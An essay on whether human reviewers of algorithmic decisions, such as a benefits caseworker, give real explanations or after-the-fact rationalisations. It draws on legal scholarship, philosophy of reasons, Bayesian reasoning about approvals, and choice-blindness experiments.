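# When human reviewers justify algorithmic decisions they do not understand

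## What is a human reviewer supposed to add to an algorithm's recommendation?

Governments, banks, hospitals and courts use software to recommend decisions about people, and many have an employee approve each recommendation before it takes effect. Often the employee also writes down the reasons, which then go to the person concerned, a manager or an appeal body. If the employee does not know why the software made its recommendation, the written reasons may have little to do with how the decision came about.

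In an invented case, a benefits office uses a statistical model trained on past claims to screen applications for income support. A woman applies after losing most of her working hours, and the model returns "refuse" with a score of 0.87. The caseworker sees the recommendation and the score but cannot see what produced them. The score came mostly from how often the claimant had changed address, which nobody in the office knows. He looks through the file for grounds to refuse, finds that two payslips are missing, signs, and writes, "The claimant has not provided sufficient evidence of her loss of income." The payslips are missing, but he has accepted the same gap in dozens of claims that the model recommended paying.

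In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was rolling out a $2.6 million Google-run AI tool for appeals over unemployment benefits, according to *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Arab Times. The Nevada Independent reported that the tool would review the material from the appeal hearing, check the relevant law and issue a ruling, which a human referee would have to sign off on. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, faults the agency says it has fixed. A referee can catch a wrong citation by looking it up, but would find it much harder to notice that a ruling rests on something it does not mention.

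### What the reviewer sees, and why it is so little

An algorithmic recommendation is a proposed decision that a computer system produces and a person then accepts, changes or rejects. The system may be a model that has learned patterns from data or a set of written rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, stresses in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the software has already selected which data matter and drawn inferences from them before a person sees the recommendation, so a human final step does not make the whole process human.

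The caseworker's ignorance could have several causes, which call for different remedies. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how American and European law treats such arrangements, traces some opacity to secrecy: a vendor protects its model as a trade secret or keeps the training data confidential. The office could in principle negotiate for access when it signs the contract. Other models are opaque because of their structure, as neural networks are, or because they combine more data than a person can follow. Disclosure helps much less with these, since the caseworker could see every number in the model and still not understand it. Sometimes the information is available but the reviewer can't interpret it. The EDPS gives the example of a risk-assessment tool for partner violence in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers reportedly often lacked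 the training to interpret its scores. Training might fix that, but it wouldn't help a caseworker whose screen shows only a word and a number.

A human in the loop is a person who can influence or override an automated system's output in an individual case. The reviewer is the human in the loop who approves, changes or rejects a recommendation, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about. In the benefits office, the caseworker is the reviewer and the claimant is the decision subject. Rubber-stamping means routinely approving recommendations without examining them. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output over other evidence.

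Rubber-stamping and automation bias can each occur without the other, though people tend to confuse them. A caseworker with four minutes per file may rubber-stamp the output of a model he distrusts, while a conscientious one may read every page and still give the score too much weight. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

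Scholars disagree about whether a reviewer who rubber-stamps an algorithm's recommendations counts as a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues deliberately include such reviewers, because laws keep putting people into automated processes without making sure they can do anything useful, and a definition that left them out would hide the problem. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, count only people with "meaningful influence" over particular cases. The wider definition is more convenient for describing what institutions do, but the stricter one is closer to what a claimant probably assumes when she reads that a caseworker has reviewed her claim.

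### Nine jobs for one person

Why have a reviewer, then? The usual thought is that people are good at what machines are bad at, so that adding a person fills the gaps. Crootof and colleagues call this a trap, because the two can also combine their weaknesses, and they complain that policymakers who require a human rarely state what the human is for. They distinguish nine possible roles:

- corrective: catching factual errors, adjusting a general rule to an unusual case, or counteracting bias;
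- resilience: taking over or stopping the system when it fails;
- justificatory: giving reasons for the decision;
- dignitary: treating the decision subject as a person rather than an object to be processed;
- accountability: being the one who answers for the result, fairly or otherwise;
- stand-in: serving as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation;
- friction: slowing things down;
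- "warm body": keeping a human job in existence;
- interface: helping people to deal with the system, for instance by entering their details or passing on its results.

One person often fills several of these roles at once, and some of them have nothing to do with better decisions. The corrective role is the easiest to check, because an auditor can count errors. MIDAS, a system Michigan once used to detect unemployment-benefit fraud, accused people and began to garnish their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. When a human reviewer took part, the error rate for fraud findings was much lower but still very high, at 44 percent. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the reviewers contributed.

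Nobody can audit the caseworker's sentence about the payslips in the same way. The sentence is true, and the refusal might even be correct under the rules, so counting errors would not reveal a problem.

### The justificatory role

The justificatory role is the task of giving reasons for a decision so that others can accept or contest it. Reasons make an unwelcome decision easier to live with, but Crootof and colleagues put at least as much weight on how people can use them. Someone who is denied parole or loses a job has to decide whether to accept the decision or fight it, and to fight it they need to know what they are arguing against. On this account, a legal system is legitimate partly because people get to tell their own story, which they can do only if they know the other side's.

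Algorithms are poor at giving reasons for their decisions. Even the designers of some deep-learning models cannot explain how the system reached its conclusion, and when a system does produce a reason, the person affected by the decision may not find it good enough. Institutions want human reviewers because people can nearly always come up with a reason, but this ability also makes it easy for reviewers to justify decisions they do not understand.

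The claimant reads the letter, finds the two payslips and sends them in. The score does not change, because it never depended on payslips. If the caseworker again looks for something to support the score, he will find another gap, and she will have spent her appeal rebutting a point that did not affect the outcome. If the letter had given no reason, she would at least have known that she did not know the basis for the decision.

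Crootof and colleagues write that, ideally, the reviewer understands the basis of the algorithm's recommendation and can interpret and explain it, as they report French administrative law requires. Otherwise, they write, the explanation is "little more than a post hoc rationalization", and some humans in the loop play "an only deceptively justificatory role". They also point out that a reviewer could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons are accurate, and experimenters have since tried to measure this effect.

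The claim fits the caseworker, but it seems too strong for every reviewer who cannot see inside a model. Suppose a colleague at the next desk ignores the score, works through the file against the eligibility rules and concludes that the claimant is ineligible. Her reasons are the basis for her own decision, and they do not become a rationalisation because the model also recommended refusal. She still cannot tell the claimant why the model recommended it. Crootof and colleagues are arguing about what the role requires, and they offer no evidence on how many reviewers resemble the caseworker rather than his colleague.

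To correct errors, a reviewer must be able to change the result. According to Crootof and colleagues, a reviewer does not need that power to justify a decision in earnest, but does need insight into how the machine reached it. An official who could not overrule the model could still justify its decision honestly if she knew that the score came from the address changes and told the claimant so. The caseworker can overrule any recommendation but cannot explain any of them. Rules that concentrate on giving reviewers authority to override would not help him explain them.

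Official guidance has begun to call for both. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, describes oversight as active involvement in which people assess outputs and, where necessary, override, suspend or disregard them. It adds that oversight is no "silver bullet". One item is that users receive plain-language summaries of the system's logic, or the reasoning for each decision under review. Because of the "or", a page on how the screening model works in general might well satisfy that item, even though the caseworker would still not know why this claim scored 0.87. A more demanding item calls for clear evidence that every decision is traceable to the grounds actually used.

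### Appearing to decide

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues consider human review from the perspective of the person subject to the decision. They separate two questions that are easy to confuse, whether a human is in the loop and whether a human appears to be. The possible answers give four combinations.

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity: an ordinary court hearing | Skeuomorphic humanity: a chatbot that passes for a person |
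| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation: a "self-driving" delivery robot that a remote worker steers | Full automation: a lottery draw |

In design, a skeuomorph is a feature that once did a job and survives as decoration, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. Chatbots are the obvious modern case, but Brennan-Marquez and colleagues extend the category to people who have no meaningful ability to influence the outcome. Their example is a clerk at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the American state office that registers cars, who turns a driver away because the driver's insurance card is digital and the rule requires paper. The clerk's presence suggests that a good enough appeal might work, but none does, because the clerk has no authority to bend the rule. They describe such a person as an ornamental part of the system's interface.

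On paper, the caseworker is manifest humanity, since he has the power to refuse the recommendation and the claimant can see his name on the letter. In practice, if he signs whatever the model recommends, his presence changes no outcomes and he moves closer to the skeuomorphic box. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that real cases come in degrees, and that people may rightly perceive that a human is present while misperceiving what the human does. The claimant does this when she sees that a caseworker signed but misunderstands what his signature meant.

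Under their definition, a reviewer can have meaningful influence by shaping either a case's concrete effects or the justification for the outcome. The caseworker has no effect on whether the claimant gets her money, but he wrote the entire justification. Read literally, the definition puts him in the loop because he wrote the sentence that misleads her. It would be better to treat the two kinds of influence separately and ask whether each reviewer who wrote the reasons also influenced the result.

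The DMV clerk admits to having no say, so the driver quickly learns that arguing is useless, but the claimant gets a letter that reads as if the caseworker had weighed the evidence. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe the human in such systems as a bait-and-switch that soothes people's concerns but offers no real recourse. They do not condemn every human veneer (many people would rather hear a grave prognosis from a doctor than from a machine), and the moral objection is strongest where the veneer deprives somebody of the chance to contest a decision.

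### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether the caseworker's signature makes the refusal more legitimate depends on whether "legitimate" is meant descriptively or normatively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain kind of belief or faith in it. In the normative sense, power or authority is legitimate when it meets some standard of justification. Applied to a single decision, perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people regard the decision as rightfully made, and normative legitimacy is whether it was rightfully made, whatever anyone thinks. A survey of claimants can measure perceived legitimacy but cannot establish normative legitimacy.

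The letter about the payslips may well raise perceived legitimacy, but it probably can't raise normative legitimacy. Some theorists don't separate the two so sharply. Under an intermediate test from the political theorist David Beetham, power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it. The claimant presumably believes that an office should refuse her only on grounds it is prepared to state. She accepts the refusal only because she doesn't know how it was reached, so it fails Beetham's test despite her acceptance.

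Appearances can still matter in their own right. As Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out, American judges must step aside when they merely look partial, to protect public faith in the courts. But that rule adds to the requirement that judges actually be impartial, whereas the reviewer in the benefits office only appears to exercise judgement.

Several recent papers reject the view that if the model identifies ineligible claims better than caseworkers do, the refusal is rightful and the wording of the letter is a detail. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) considers almost the same case, in which a system classifies benefit claims correctly but the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule, and concludes that legitimacy is not only a matter of correcting errors. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a public agency's legitimacy also depends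 on reasoned decisions and on review, so accuracy is necessary but not enough. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further and holds that the chain of authorisation must end in a human decision-maker. It also describes human oversight in welfare eligibility, bail and immigration as increasingly nominal, a factual claim that needs evidence from particular offices.

The accuracy argument deserves more serious consideration because it resembles the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legitimate authority. Raz held that one party normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first party's directives than by using their own judgement. He was writing about people and institutions, but if the idea also applies to software, a caseworker who applies the eligibility rules more faithfully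 by deferring to the model has a good reason to defer. He could say in the letter that the model recommended refusal and has usually been right about claims like this one. The claimant could then ask how often it is wrong, and about whom. But the argument doesn't justify telling her that her payslips were the problem.

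## What separates an explanation from a rationalisation?

The caseworker could have put several different sentences in the file under the same refusal. Suppose the file also holds a bank statement showing savings above the limit for income support, and that he signed without opening it. Four sentences might then appear:

- an explanation: "The model recommended refusal mainly because the claimant has often changed address, and I followed it."
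- an independent justification: "I checked the file against the eligibility rules. The claimant's savings are above the limit."
- a track-record reason: "The model recommended refusal. It has been right on about nine in ten claims, so I followed it."
- a rationalisation: "The claimant has not provided sufficient evidence of her loss of income."

An explanation is an account of what produced the outcome. It can be accurate and still embarrassing, as when the outcome depended on the applicant moving house, which no eligibility rule mentions. An independent justification consists of reasons the reviewer reaches by examining the case, whatever the model relied on. The colleague at the next desk could honestly write the sentence about savings if she had read the bank statement before deciding. A track-record reason is that the system has usually been right on cases of this kind. A rationalisation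 consists of reasons presented as the basis of a decision that they played no part in producing.

Philosophers distinguish the reasons that favour an act from the reasons for which somebody does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which favours it, but the government may have introduced it to enrich ministers who had invested in a low-sugar brand. Donald Davidson made the underlying point in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", writing that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). For it to be the reason why he did it, he must have acted because he had that reason, and Davidson took this "because" to be causal.

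The encyclopedia adds a further category, reasons that explain an act without having motivated it, which is needed to describe the benefits office case. The missing payslips are a weak reason to refuse the claim, and the score is the caseworker's reason for refusing it. The address changes explain the refusal, but they were nobody's reason for it, because nobody in the office knows about them. Before the office bought the model, an official would normally have considered the facts that settled a claim.

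Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, applies a similar division to machine decisions. Someone who asks "Why is that the decision?" may want a description of the features and logic the system used, or a justification that gives them grounds to accept the result. People who demand an explanation generally want both, and want them to match. Cox calls this an aligned explanation. The caseworker's letter gives a justification with no matching description.

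### Three tests

The causal test is whether the stated reason helped to produce the outcome. The counterfactual test is whether the outcome would have differed had the reason been false. The reversal test is whether the reviewer would have written equally good reasons for the opposite result if the model had recommended it on the same file.

| What the reviewer cites | Causal test | Counterfactual test | Reversal test |
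|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes (explanation) | Yes, they raised the score he followed | Probably, since a settled address would have lowered the score | Yes, he would have explained the opposite output |
| Savings (independent justification) | Yes, she read the statement and then decided | Yes, unless she had another sufficient ground | No, she would still have refused |
| The model's record (track-record reason) | Yes, if he knew the record and deferred because of it | Yes, if he would stop following a worse model | Yes, "the model recommended payment, and it is usually right" |
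| Payslips (rationalisation) | No, he looked for them after deciding | No, he would have found another gap | Yes, "the gaps in the claimant's file are minor" |

The causal test needs refining, as an example from Davidson shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. The want caused him to loosen his hold, but he did not let go for that reason. Similarly, an untidy file with missing payslips might irritate a caseworker into signing a refusal without reading on. The missing payslips would then have contributed to the refusal, but only by irritating the caseworker. A reason has to cause the act "in the right way", and Speaks notes that it is difficult to spell out what that means.

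The counterfactual test is easier to apply from outside, because an auditor can compare files. If the caseworker paid dozens of other claims despite missing payslips, that is good evidence that the payslips made no difference to this one. The test also shows when a model's track record is not a reviewer's real reason for signing, because the reviewer would have signed however inaccurate the model was. The test fails when a decision has two grounds and either would have been enough. If the colleague found both excess savings and a missed deadline, she would still have refused the claim had either one been corrected, although both were her reasons. An auditor would have to ask what she would have done if she had found neither problem.

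Lumbroso (2026), writing in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* about people who delegate work to AI agents, argues that the record of every consequential choice should include the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that a third party can test. Without that condition, an outsider cannot tell a considered decision from a rubber stamp. The caseworker would have to add, "I would have approved this claim with the two payslips." He could make that up as easily as he made up the reason, but the claimant could then send the payslips and hold him to it. Lumbroso's evidence is thin, mostly accounts of Lumbroso's own software projects, so the proposal still needs a trial in an office like this one.

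Two honest sentences fail the reversal test. The caseworker who relies on the model's record and the one who explains its output would each have written an equally good sentence for the opposite recommendation. The test detects dependence on the recommendation, but that dependence misleads people only when the reviewer hides it, and both caseworkers state it openly.

### How much is an approval worth to an outsider?

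A manager or an appeal body often sees little more than a reviewer's approval. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong, and a rubber-stamping reviewer approves 98% of each group. He passes 882 right recommendations and 98 wrong ones, so 90% of his approvals are right. An outsider who knew the model's accuracy could have assumed the same rate without his review.

Now suppose a more selective reviewer also approves 98% of the right recommendations but only 50% of the wrong ones. She passes 882 right and 50 wrong, and 882 out of 932 is about 94.6%. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

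odds of being right after approval = odds before × (approval rate for right ones ÷ approval rate for wrong ones)

The odds start at 9 to 1. The rubber-stamper multiplies them by 98/98, which leaves them unchanged. The selective reviewer multiplies them by 98/50, which raises them to 17.64 to 1. Her seniority and the hours she spends on each file matter only to the extent that they change that ratio.

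The rubber-stamper can even make the office's decisions worse. He rejects 18 correct recommendations and 2 wrong ones. If each rejection reverses the decision, the office ends up with 884 correct decisions, compared with 900 with no reviewer and 932 with the selective reviewer.

An outsider can't use the overall approval rate to tell a reviewer who catches some errors from a rubber-stamper. A reviewer who approved all 900 right recommendations and 80 of the 100 wrong ones would also approve 980 in total, and about 91.8% of those would be right. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out independently which recommendations were wrong.

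Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a related problem, in which a layperson tries to choose between two experts by counting who agrees with each. If one expert is a guru with slavish followers, their agreement shouldn't make anyone trust the guru more, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it uncritically. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman relies on a "non-independence principle" that is not true in general. The arithmetic is consistent with that objection. The selective reviewer may well start from the recommendation, so her opinion isn't independent of it, but her approval is still informative because she withholds it more often when the model is wrong. The rubber-stamper's approval carries no information because we assume he approves at the same rate whether the model is right or wrong.

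The same rule applies to written reasons. If the caseworker would have given equally good reasons for a wrong recommendation, the reasons don't change the odds that the caseworker is selective, even though citing particular documents, such as the missing payslips, may well make a reader think so.

### Good reasons, sincere reasons and half-understood models

Suppose a caseworker signs a refusal because of an algorithm's score, then opens the bank statement and writes that the claimant's savings are above the limit. Savings above the limit disqualify the claimant, so the refusal is correct. The caseworker's stated reason is still a rationalisation if he would have refused whatever the statement showed. This doesn't change the claimant's entitlement, since an appeal body could check the balance and uphold the refusal.

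Cox argues that the claimant has lost any assurance that the office treats like cases alike, because another person might match her on every stated ground, differ on the features that actually drove the result, and get a better decision. Here that other person has the same savings but one settled address, so the model recommends payment and the caseworker never opens the bank statement.

A justification can come after the decision without being a rationalisation. People often reach a conclusion and then look for support, which is a real check if finding none would change their minds. If the caseworker had been prepared to reverse the refusal on finding nothing, the bank statement would be his reason for letting it stand. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, describes a similar effect, the "show your work" phenomenon, in which people who have to set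 out their reasoning tend to notice its loopholes and inconsistencies. Strandburg is discussing rule-writers, but a reviewer could benefit in the same way if he were willing to change the decision when the file didn't support it. The caseworker isn't willing to, and he could find a gap to cite in almost any file.

He may also believe what he writes, perhaps because he never noticed that he had decided from the score before he saw the gap. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake at length. His sentence is then sincere but still a rationalisation, because the word describes how the reason relates to the decision and does not imply a lie. Davidson thought that people usually know their own reasons without needing evidence, but allowed that evidence may "on rare occasions" show them to be wrong. If such errors are not so rare, asking a reviewer how he decided is a poor way to find out.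 The reviewer's sincerity affects whether he deserves blame, but the claimant gets the same misleading letter either way.

Many reviewers probably understand something about their system. A caseworker who has read the documentation might know that the model uses address history, earnings and previous claims, and that its developers trained it to predict whether a claim would end in refusal. She still wouldn't know how it combined those inputs for a particular claimant. In Strandburg's analysis, the unexplained part is only the computation that turns inputs into a prediction. An agency can explain the rest as easily as a conventional rule, including what the tool is supposed to assess, which outcome stands in for that, which inputs it uses, and how officials should combine its output with other information. It can also describe the training data and the test results. Strandburg argues that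 where the law requires disclosure of a rule, trade secrecy should not excuse an agency from explaining the rule's components.

The caseworker could write, "The model predicts whether a claim will end in refusal, using address history, earnings and previous claims. I do not know which of these mattered most here." This partial explanation is useful because the claimant could object that past refusals are a bad guide to who is eligible, or that the model should not use address history. The caseworker would be rationalising only if she filled in the part she doesn't know, for instance by writing that low earnings drove the score. If she also assessed the file herself, she should say so.

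A common reply is that nobody can see inside an official's head either. Cox goes further, arguing that even a conscientious judge who knows her own reasons often cannot give an aligned explanation because of normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts. To take an invented example, a judge torn between two readings of a statute might choose the ruling that would do least harm if she has picked the wrong reading, then publish an opinion that argues for one reading throughout. Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations gives no reason to prefer human judges to machines. That may be right about judges, but it doesn't defend the caseworker, because nobody weighed the payslips, while the judge did weigh the argument she published.

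Strandburg's different answer to the reply about human minds is that legal systems require reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. Legal systems do not expect those reasons to be an accurate report of anyone's thoughts. Having to give reasons disciplines the writer and gives other people something to check. On this view the causal test is too strict, since a refusal could be properly reasoned whenever the stated grounds support it and survive scrutiny. This view has considerable merit, and it suggests that the reversal test matters more in practice than the causal one, because a duty to give reasons can discipline reviewers only if they sometimes fail to find them.

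### Can a good track record replace understanding?

Medicine shows that people can be justified in relying on something they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Trials have also overturned treatments that had a persuasive theory behind them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they expected that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, but it did not. Defenders of opaque medical software cite this history to argue that accuracy in careful tests should count for more than a mechanism people can follow. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because its doctors can understand it, some patients will get a worse diagnosis.

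The philosophical version of this argument goes by the name of computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, worked it out for computer simulations, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. It holds that an algorithm's output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can trace the functions and variables inside. Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability:

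- verification and validation, roughly whether the program computes what it should and whether its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, or whether results hold up when the assumptions change;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use;
- expert knowledge.

All this supports citing a model's track record as a reason. Goldman points out that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones, such as the expert's past performance. A caseworker in that position is entitled to rely on the model and to say so.

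But a model's track record is hard to establish in a benefits office, because the office knows which past claims it refused but not necessarily which of those refusals were correct. A model that reproduced the office's past mistakes would therefore score well. Strandburg gives a parallel from the courts, where a judge may want to know whether a defendant would commit a serious crime if released, but the data record arrests for any crime.

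The model's accuracy record also has to hold for people like the claimant. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims come from people who move often, and the model is right on 60 of those and on 840 of the other 900. It is still right in 90% of all cases, but a frequent mover who reads "about nine in ten" in her letter would be badly misled, because the model is right in only 60% of cases like hers.

Good test results can hide a dangerous pattern, as Strandburg shows with a model for triaging pneumonia patients that did very well in validation. Researchers then built a less accurate but readable model from the same data and found that it treated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients are at high risk, but they had done well because hospitals routinely put them in intensive care. The opaque model had presumably picked up the same pattern, but the researchers could not have detected it there.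 Defenders of reliability reply that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. This seems right, but somebody has to notice the difference between those two uses, and the researchers noticed it by reading the simpler model.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, raise a different objection on behalf of the person being judged. They hold that people have a claim to understand how a system judged them in important matters, even if the system is reliable. Part of the claim rests on what they call practical agency, because a person needs the information to decide what to do next, such as whether to appeal. The rest concerns cognitive agency, the ability to make sense of what has happened in one's own life, which matters even when the person can take no further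 action.

Rubel and colleagues discuss the case of the Houston school district, which rated teachers with a commercial formula and pushed some out because of their scores alone. The vendor treated the formula as a trade secret, so teachers could not learn how to improve their scores or check that the district had calculated them correctly. The district also declined to correct errors, saying that changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for everyone and might alter other teachers' results. Rubel and colleagues add that a dismissed teacher who knew the formula was flawed might at least have kept her sense of self-worth.

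Even if computational reliabilism is correct, it does not answer this objection, because it concerns whether the office should believe the recommendation, while Rubel and colleagues ask what the office owes the person it turns away. The comparison with medicine is also weaker here. A patient on lithium can see whether her mood improves, and can usually stop taking the drug if it doesn't. A claimant cannot opt out of a refusal, and the office may never find out that the decision was wrong.

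Still, the objection doesn't always call for an explanation of the model. If the colleague refuses because of the savings, and really would have paid otherwise, the claimant knows why she was refused and can dispute the balance, whatever the score was based on. The track-record sentence lets her ask about error rates, but not contest anything about herself.

### Why the reviewer needs an explanation too

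Strandburg complains that the debate about opaque models has concentrated on what to tell decision subjects, when the people who run a decision system also need explanations. In large systems, agenda setters choose the goals, rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to individual cases. The caseworker is an adjudicator, and institutions commonly count on adjudicators to notice when a general rule fits an unusual case badly. But he cannot tell whether or how an opaque score has left out something relevant.

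Two American examples show when a decision-maker needs to understand the basis for a rule. Many states set a blood-alcohol level above which a court must find a driver intoxicated. The court can apply that limit without knowing its basis, because it doesn't have to weigh the number against anything else. The federal sentencing guidelines, however, are advisory, so a judge must consider whether to depart from them in a particular case. Strandburg argues that a judge can't do that sensibly without understanding the basis for the suggested sentence.

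The benefits model resembles the guidelines. Suppose the file shows that the claimant moved four times in a year to escape a violent partner. If the caseworker knew that the score came mostly from address changes, he would see that it should count for very little here, and he might well pay the claim. But he has no way of knowing that her moves affected the score. He might adjust for her circumstances anyway, but if the model already allowed for them, he would be adjusting for them a second time.

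Strandburg concludes that rulemakers should specify in advance how adjudicators combine a tool's output with their own findings, and that the depth of information available about the tool limits which combinations will work. Caseworkers probably cannot follow an instruction to treat an unexplained score of 0.87 as one factor among several.

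## Why do people give reasons that did not drive their decision?

If the caseworker sincerely believes that he refused the claim because of the payslips, he is making a mistake that Davidson thought rare. Psychologists have since found several situations in which people easily make this mistake without noticing.

### Stockings and plausible stories

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe two studies they ran in shops, disguised as a consumer survey. Passers-by looked at a row of four garments, said which was the best quality and explained why. In one study, 378 people compared different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose items further to the right, and they preferred the rightmost stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers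 asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

The preference for items on the right may be specific to that setting. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists many later studies in which people favoured the middle of a row instead. But the argument only requires that an item's position, wherever it was, influenced people who then gave other reasons for their choice.

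Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly lead someone to make such a choice, rather than recalling how they decided. Someone explaining why they liked a stocking would therefore cite its knit rather than its place on the table, because only the knit seems a plausible reason for liking it.

In the same paper, Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this idea with a task much closer to the benefits office. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then reported how each detail had affected each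 rating. A separate group, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would affect a person's ratings.

The outsiders' guesses closely matched the participants' reports about themselves, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. On intelligence, the participants' reports were accurate (0.94), but so were the outsiders' guesses (0.98). On the other three ratings, the participants' reports had little relation to what had influenced them (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). Participants were no better than outsiders at identifying what had influenced their judgements. If the caseworker's reasons come about in the same way, he is reporting why offices generally refuse claims, and missing payslips are a standard reason.

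In another of the 1977 studies, students heard how one individual had behaved in each of three experiments, then estimated how people would behave on average. The example's influence ranged from huge to nil, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. So asking a reviewer how much weight he gave to a score of 0.87 may reveal little about how much it influenced him. In a further study, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms, and insisted that these had made them dislike him. In fact, their dislike of him had made these traits seem unpleasant. A caseworker could confuse cause and effect in the same way. The score could make an ordinary gap in the file look serious, and he could then remember the gap as the reason he doubted the claim.

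Nisbett and Wilson concede that position may have been only one cause among several, so shoppers could have been right that something else mattered more. Some may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that not knowing what caused a choice differs from failing to introspect on the choice itself. On this view, a shopper could know that she compared the stockings for sheerness and settled on the fourth pair without knowing that its position had influenced the comparison. Her introspection may then be sound, but a claimant still needs to know what influenced the decision.

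### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study compared groups, so it couldn't show that any particular shopper's reason was false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could do so for its participants, using a card trick. The 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

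Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. The experimenters used the term "choice blindness" to describe how people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice and then give reasons for one they did not make.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotional engagement, detail or certainty between those explanations and the rest. Some participants cited features that only the face in their hand had, so those features can't have been their reason for choosing the other one. Others described the face they had originally picked, such as one who praised a smile while looking at a solemn woman. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that many participants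 had simply been too polite to object. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, later repeated the trick with jam and tea. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) ran the experiment with text, which is what reviewers mostly work with. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI-written responses, as annotators do when developers train models on human preferences. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. The workers did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Their justifications for the unreported swaps were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for choices they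 had actually made.

Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they described.

| Category | Share of the 200 swaps | What the worker wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 9% | An objection that this was not the chosen response |
| Accepted | 21% | Praise for something found only in the swapped-in response, such as a list of steps |
| Recalled | 34.5% | Praise for something found only in the response originally chosen |
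| Generic | 35.5% | Nothing traceable to either response, such as "Good response. I like it" |

Only the accepted justifications are clear confabulation, meaning invented reasons that the person sincerely offers as real. They cite something that the response the worker chose didn't contain. One worker picked an answer explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer came from the planet Venus, but after the swap praised as "specific and accurate" a sentence that called Lucifer a planet. A recalled justification may be the worker's true reason, attached to the wrong text. A generic one could be true of either response, or could come from somebody who never had a particular reason. The 91% is therefore the rate of missed swaps, and the rate of demonstrably invented reasons is much lower, at 42 out of 200.

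There are other reasons for caution. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance, so many of them probably had no strong preference. Nine never objected to a swap during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire at the end, so they may have noticed and given reasons anyway. Wu argues that whether they noticed makes no difference to the training data, since the wrong label goes in either way. It does matter for improving human review, because people who notice a problem and keep quiet need a different remedy from people who miss it. Language models did the initial sorting, although Wu reports manual checks.

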